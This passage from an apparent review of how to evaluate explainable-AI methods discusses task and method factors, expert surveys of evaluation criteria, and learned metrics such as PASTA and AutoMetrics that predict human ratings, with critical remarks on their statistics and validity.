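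The heat-map experiment by Colin and colleagues gives a small table of this type, with six methods and three simplified tasks. The methods' usefulness on the husky task correlated at about −0.83 with their usefulness on the fox task, so a single overall quality could not explain both. But no method helped significantly on the fox task, and the differences there may be noise.

### Candidate factors and how to test them

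Doshi-Velez and Kim also guessed at the dimensions in advance, so that researchers could test them in cheaper, simplified experiments. One guess comes from their view that people need explanations because the formal problem leaves out something they care about. For example, a system may be designed to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drug. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and use in calculations.

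In the table below, a cognitive chunk is a basic unit of an explanation, such as a variable or a prototype. The factors are theirs, and the last column gives one possible test of each.

| Factor | Example of a difference | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| **Of the task** | | |
| Global or local | A model's general biases, or one refused loan | Ask some people to describe the overall pattern and others to judge single cases |
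| What is left unspecified, and how much | A missing input, or a goal the model ignores | Build in each kind of gap and see which explanations expose it |
| Time | Minutes at a bedside, or days with a data set | Change the time limit |
| Expertise | A clinician, or a hospital ethicist | Give both groups the same cases |
| **Of the method** | | |
| Form of chunks | Raw variables, derived concepts or prototypes | Present the same information in each form |
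| Number of chunks | Five variables, or five prototypes | Change the number separately for each form |
| Structure | A flat list, or a hierarchy | Rearrange the same content |
| Interactions | Effects that add up, or that depend on each other | Compare models of equal size with and without interactions |
| Uncertainty | A bare prediction, or one with a probability | Add accurate probabilities and see whether people catch more errors |

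A task factor helps researchers choose between explanation methods only if it changes which method works better. If a shorter time limit lowers people's accuracy by ten points with every method, the task is harder but there is no reason to switch methods. Each test of a task factor therefore needs at least two methods and a comparison of the gap between them under two conditions. Detecting a change in that gap takes about four times as many participants in total as detecting a gap of the same size under one condition.

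The list also implies a risky prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive language on social media may have similar needs, because both involve a quick decision about a single case. If so, methods that help doctors more should also help moderators more. If they don't, the list is missing a factor that matters. The alien-diet experiments tested the effects of the number and structure of chunks, but not whether those effects carry over between tasks as different as these.

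### Asking people what they need

Researchers can also ask users what they need instead of inferring it from performance. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) discusses the table and proposes drawing up the requirements with the user before designing an algorithm to meet them. A chemist, for instance, might ask for explanations in a query language that describes parts of molecules. The proposal is modelled on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that an explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" and that the context determines which kinds of reason are relevant. Asking users takes much less work than filling the table, but they may prefer explanations that help them less, as people did with the ingredient lists in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments.

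Liao and colleagues surveyed such needs by asking 35 experts in explainable AI to rate the importance of 12 evaluation criteria from 1 to 5 in up to six contexts, such as supporting a decision or auditing a model. Then 32 crowdworkers with investment experience did the same for five of the contexts. The table shows some of the combined averages. Capability assessment means finding out what an AI system can and cannot do.

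| Criterion | Capability assessment | Decision support | Model auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Communicating the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall, closely followed by openness about the explanation's own limits. Compactness, which many popular proxies measure, came second to last. Those proxies may still be useful, because a short explanation may be easier to understand, and people rated ease of understanding much higher than compactness.

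The importance experts gave to the criteria varied with the context but not significantly with the application (investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending). If this is right, a team could use the same criteria to audit a loan model and a medical one. But only about seven experts rated each application, so the survey could easily have missed differences. The effect of context is also uncertain. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.038 for it, but the reported *F* value would imply a far smaller *p*-value, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

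Liao and colleagues suggest scoring a method on every criterion and adding up the scores, weighted by their importance in the given context. This has the same form as the formula for the invented table, except that the researchers name the factors in advance and ask people for the needs. In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another. Suppose a team uses the ratings for auditing as weights, and two explanations differ on only three criteria. One scores 0 for faithfulness and 1 for both completeness and ease of understanding, for a total of 7.88. The other scores 1 for faithfulness and 0.4 for the other two, for a total of 7.81. The team would choose the completely unfaithful explanation unless it also required a minimum score for faithfulness.

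Liao and colleagues point out that the ratings are also opinions about imagined situations. Nobody in the survey used an explanation to do anything. Even with the right weights, a team would need a valid score for each criterion. Liao and colleagues know of no established measure for communicating uncertainty, one of the highest-rated criteria. Other criteria have too many measures. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of mathematical definitions, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They group the formulas by what each measures so that researchers can choose one that suits their task. This makes the choice clearer but does not validate the chosen formula.

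### Learning the proxy from human ratings

Another approach is to collect human ratings and train a program to predict them, without deciding in advance what makes an explanation good. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) did this for image classifiers with PASTA. Twenty-four people gave about 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods, answering six questions that included whether an explanation matched how they would explain the class themselves and whether it was easy to understand. A vision-language model turns each explanation into a list of numbers, and a small network uses these to predict the most common of five ratings.

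The team tested this score on images and explanation methods left out of its training data. The Spearman correlation with people's ratings was 0.50 for the question about matching one's own explanation and 0.25 for ease of understanding. Individual annotators agreed with the most common rating much more closely, at 0.84 and 0.72, though their own votes probably helped determine it. The score therefore predicts plausibility better than clarity, and the test did not involve a new audience.

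Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared their score with an earlier benchmark of three methods and described the rankings as consistent. Guided backpropagation is last in both rankings, but a different method is first in each.

The team then used the score to guide a method that builds heat maps from random masks. Giving the score some weight made the maps slightly more precise, but when the team optimised for it alone, the maps began to highlight spurious areas and omit others.

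*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* tested a learned score in a very different setting, predicting whether a football shot will result in a goal. People rated 1,050 explanations that showed how factors such as distance to the goal affected the prediction. After retraining on these ratings, an adapted version of PASTA ranked a good explanation above a poor one only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's own filter, which also uses measures of faithfulness and stability, reached 64%. The comparison puts PASTA at a disadvantage because the adaptation dropped the vision-language model. But even 64% is modest, and it comes from data that excluded the explanations on which raters disagreed most.

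*AutoMetrics* applies the idea to text in general. A language model generates criteria for a task, the program adds suitable metrics from a library of 48 existing ones, and a regression on human labels sets the weight of each. On unseen examples from five tasks, none about explanations, Kendall's τ between the combined metric and human judgements ranged from 0.15 for code completion to 0.38 for product descriptions. For simplified sentences it was 0.32, meaning the metric ordered about two thirds of pairs as people did.

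These correlations levelled off at about 80 labelled examples on all three data sets where the team varied the number, although it tried up to 640 on two of them. Eighty examples are therefore enough to reach the highest correlation the method can achieve, which may be low. A team also needs separate examples to check the result, and with 80 of those, an observed correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.09 to 0.49.

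Training on a learned metric can improve real performance. *AutoMetrics* used one to improve an airline-booking assistant whose success could be checked independently of the metric. The assistant's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when it was optimised directly for verified success. Explanations rarely come with such an independent check.

### General factors, local validity or a learned judge

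The best argument for a few general factors is that all readers have limited memory and attention, whatever the task. An explanation that overloads a doctor will probably overload a loan officer too. Philosophers have also identified qualities that good explanations share. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) lists several, including sensitivity to the listener's interests and a fit with the listener's background knowledge. But it notes that there may be no single correct way to weigh such qualities, since improving one can mean neglecting another. This is the main difficulty for a general theory. In the invented table, a researcher who knows that speed and completeness both matter still can't choose between the rule list and the full set of weights without knowing how much each matters for the task.

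*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) goes further and argues that a good explanation depends on the recipient, the recipient's goal and the circumstances, so that finding one is an ill-defined problem at present. Much of the human evidence fits the view that a proxy's validity is specific to its setting. Most of the metrics that tracked ratings of counterfactuals about mushrooms did not track ratings of those about obesity, and preferences for explanations of the same food photographs reversed when the task changed. Taken literally, though, this view would make proxies useless, because a proxy is only worth having for explanations that nobody has tested. A hospital that validates a score on last year's patients has to assume that this year's are similar enough, and it needs at least a rough theory of which differences matter to defend that assumption.

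A learned judge can predict ratings without anyone knowing why people gave them. If 80 new labels are enough for each new setting, a team could retrain the judge and check it on fresh data. The main difficulty is that the judge learns to predict answers to whatever question people were asked, so one trained on plausibility ratings can give higher scores to explanations that lead to worse decisions. Someone also has to decide when a setting is new enough to require retraining, which again depends on knowing which differences matter.

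Researchers could help decide between these views by measuring how well people do several real tasks with the same set of explanation methods, leaving one task out, and predicting which methods work best on it. If a few general factors are enough, a description of the omitted task's time limit, users and purpose should be enough to rank the methods roughly correctly, whereas if validity is strictly local, the prediction should fail. A learned judge would have to rank the methods without any labels from that task. The PASTA team held out images and methods when it tested its score, but every rating came from the same 24 people answering the same questions.
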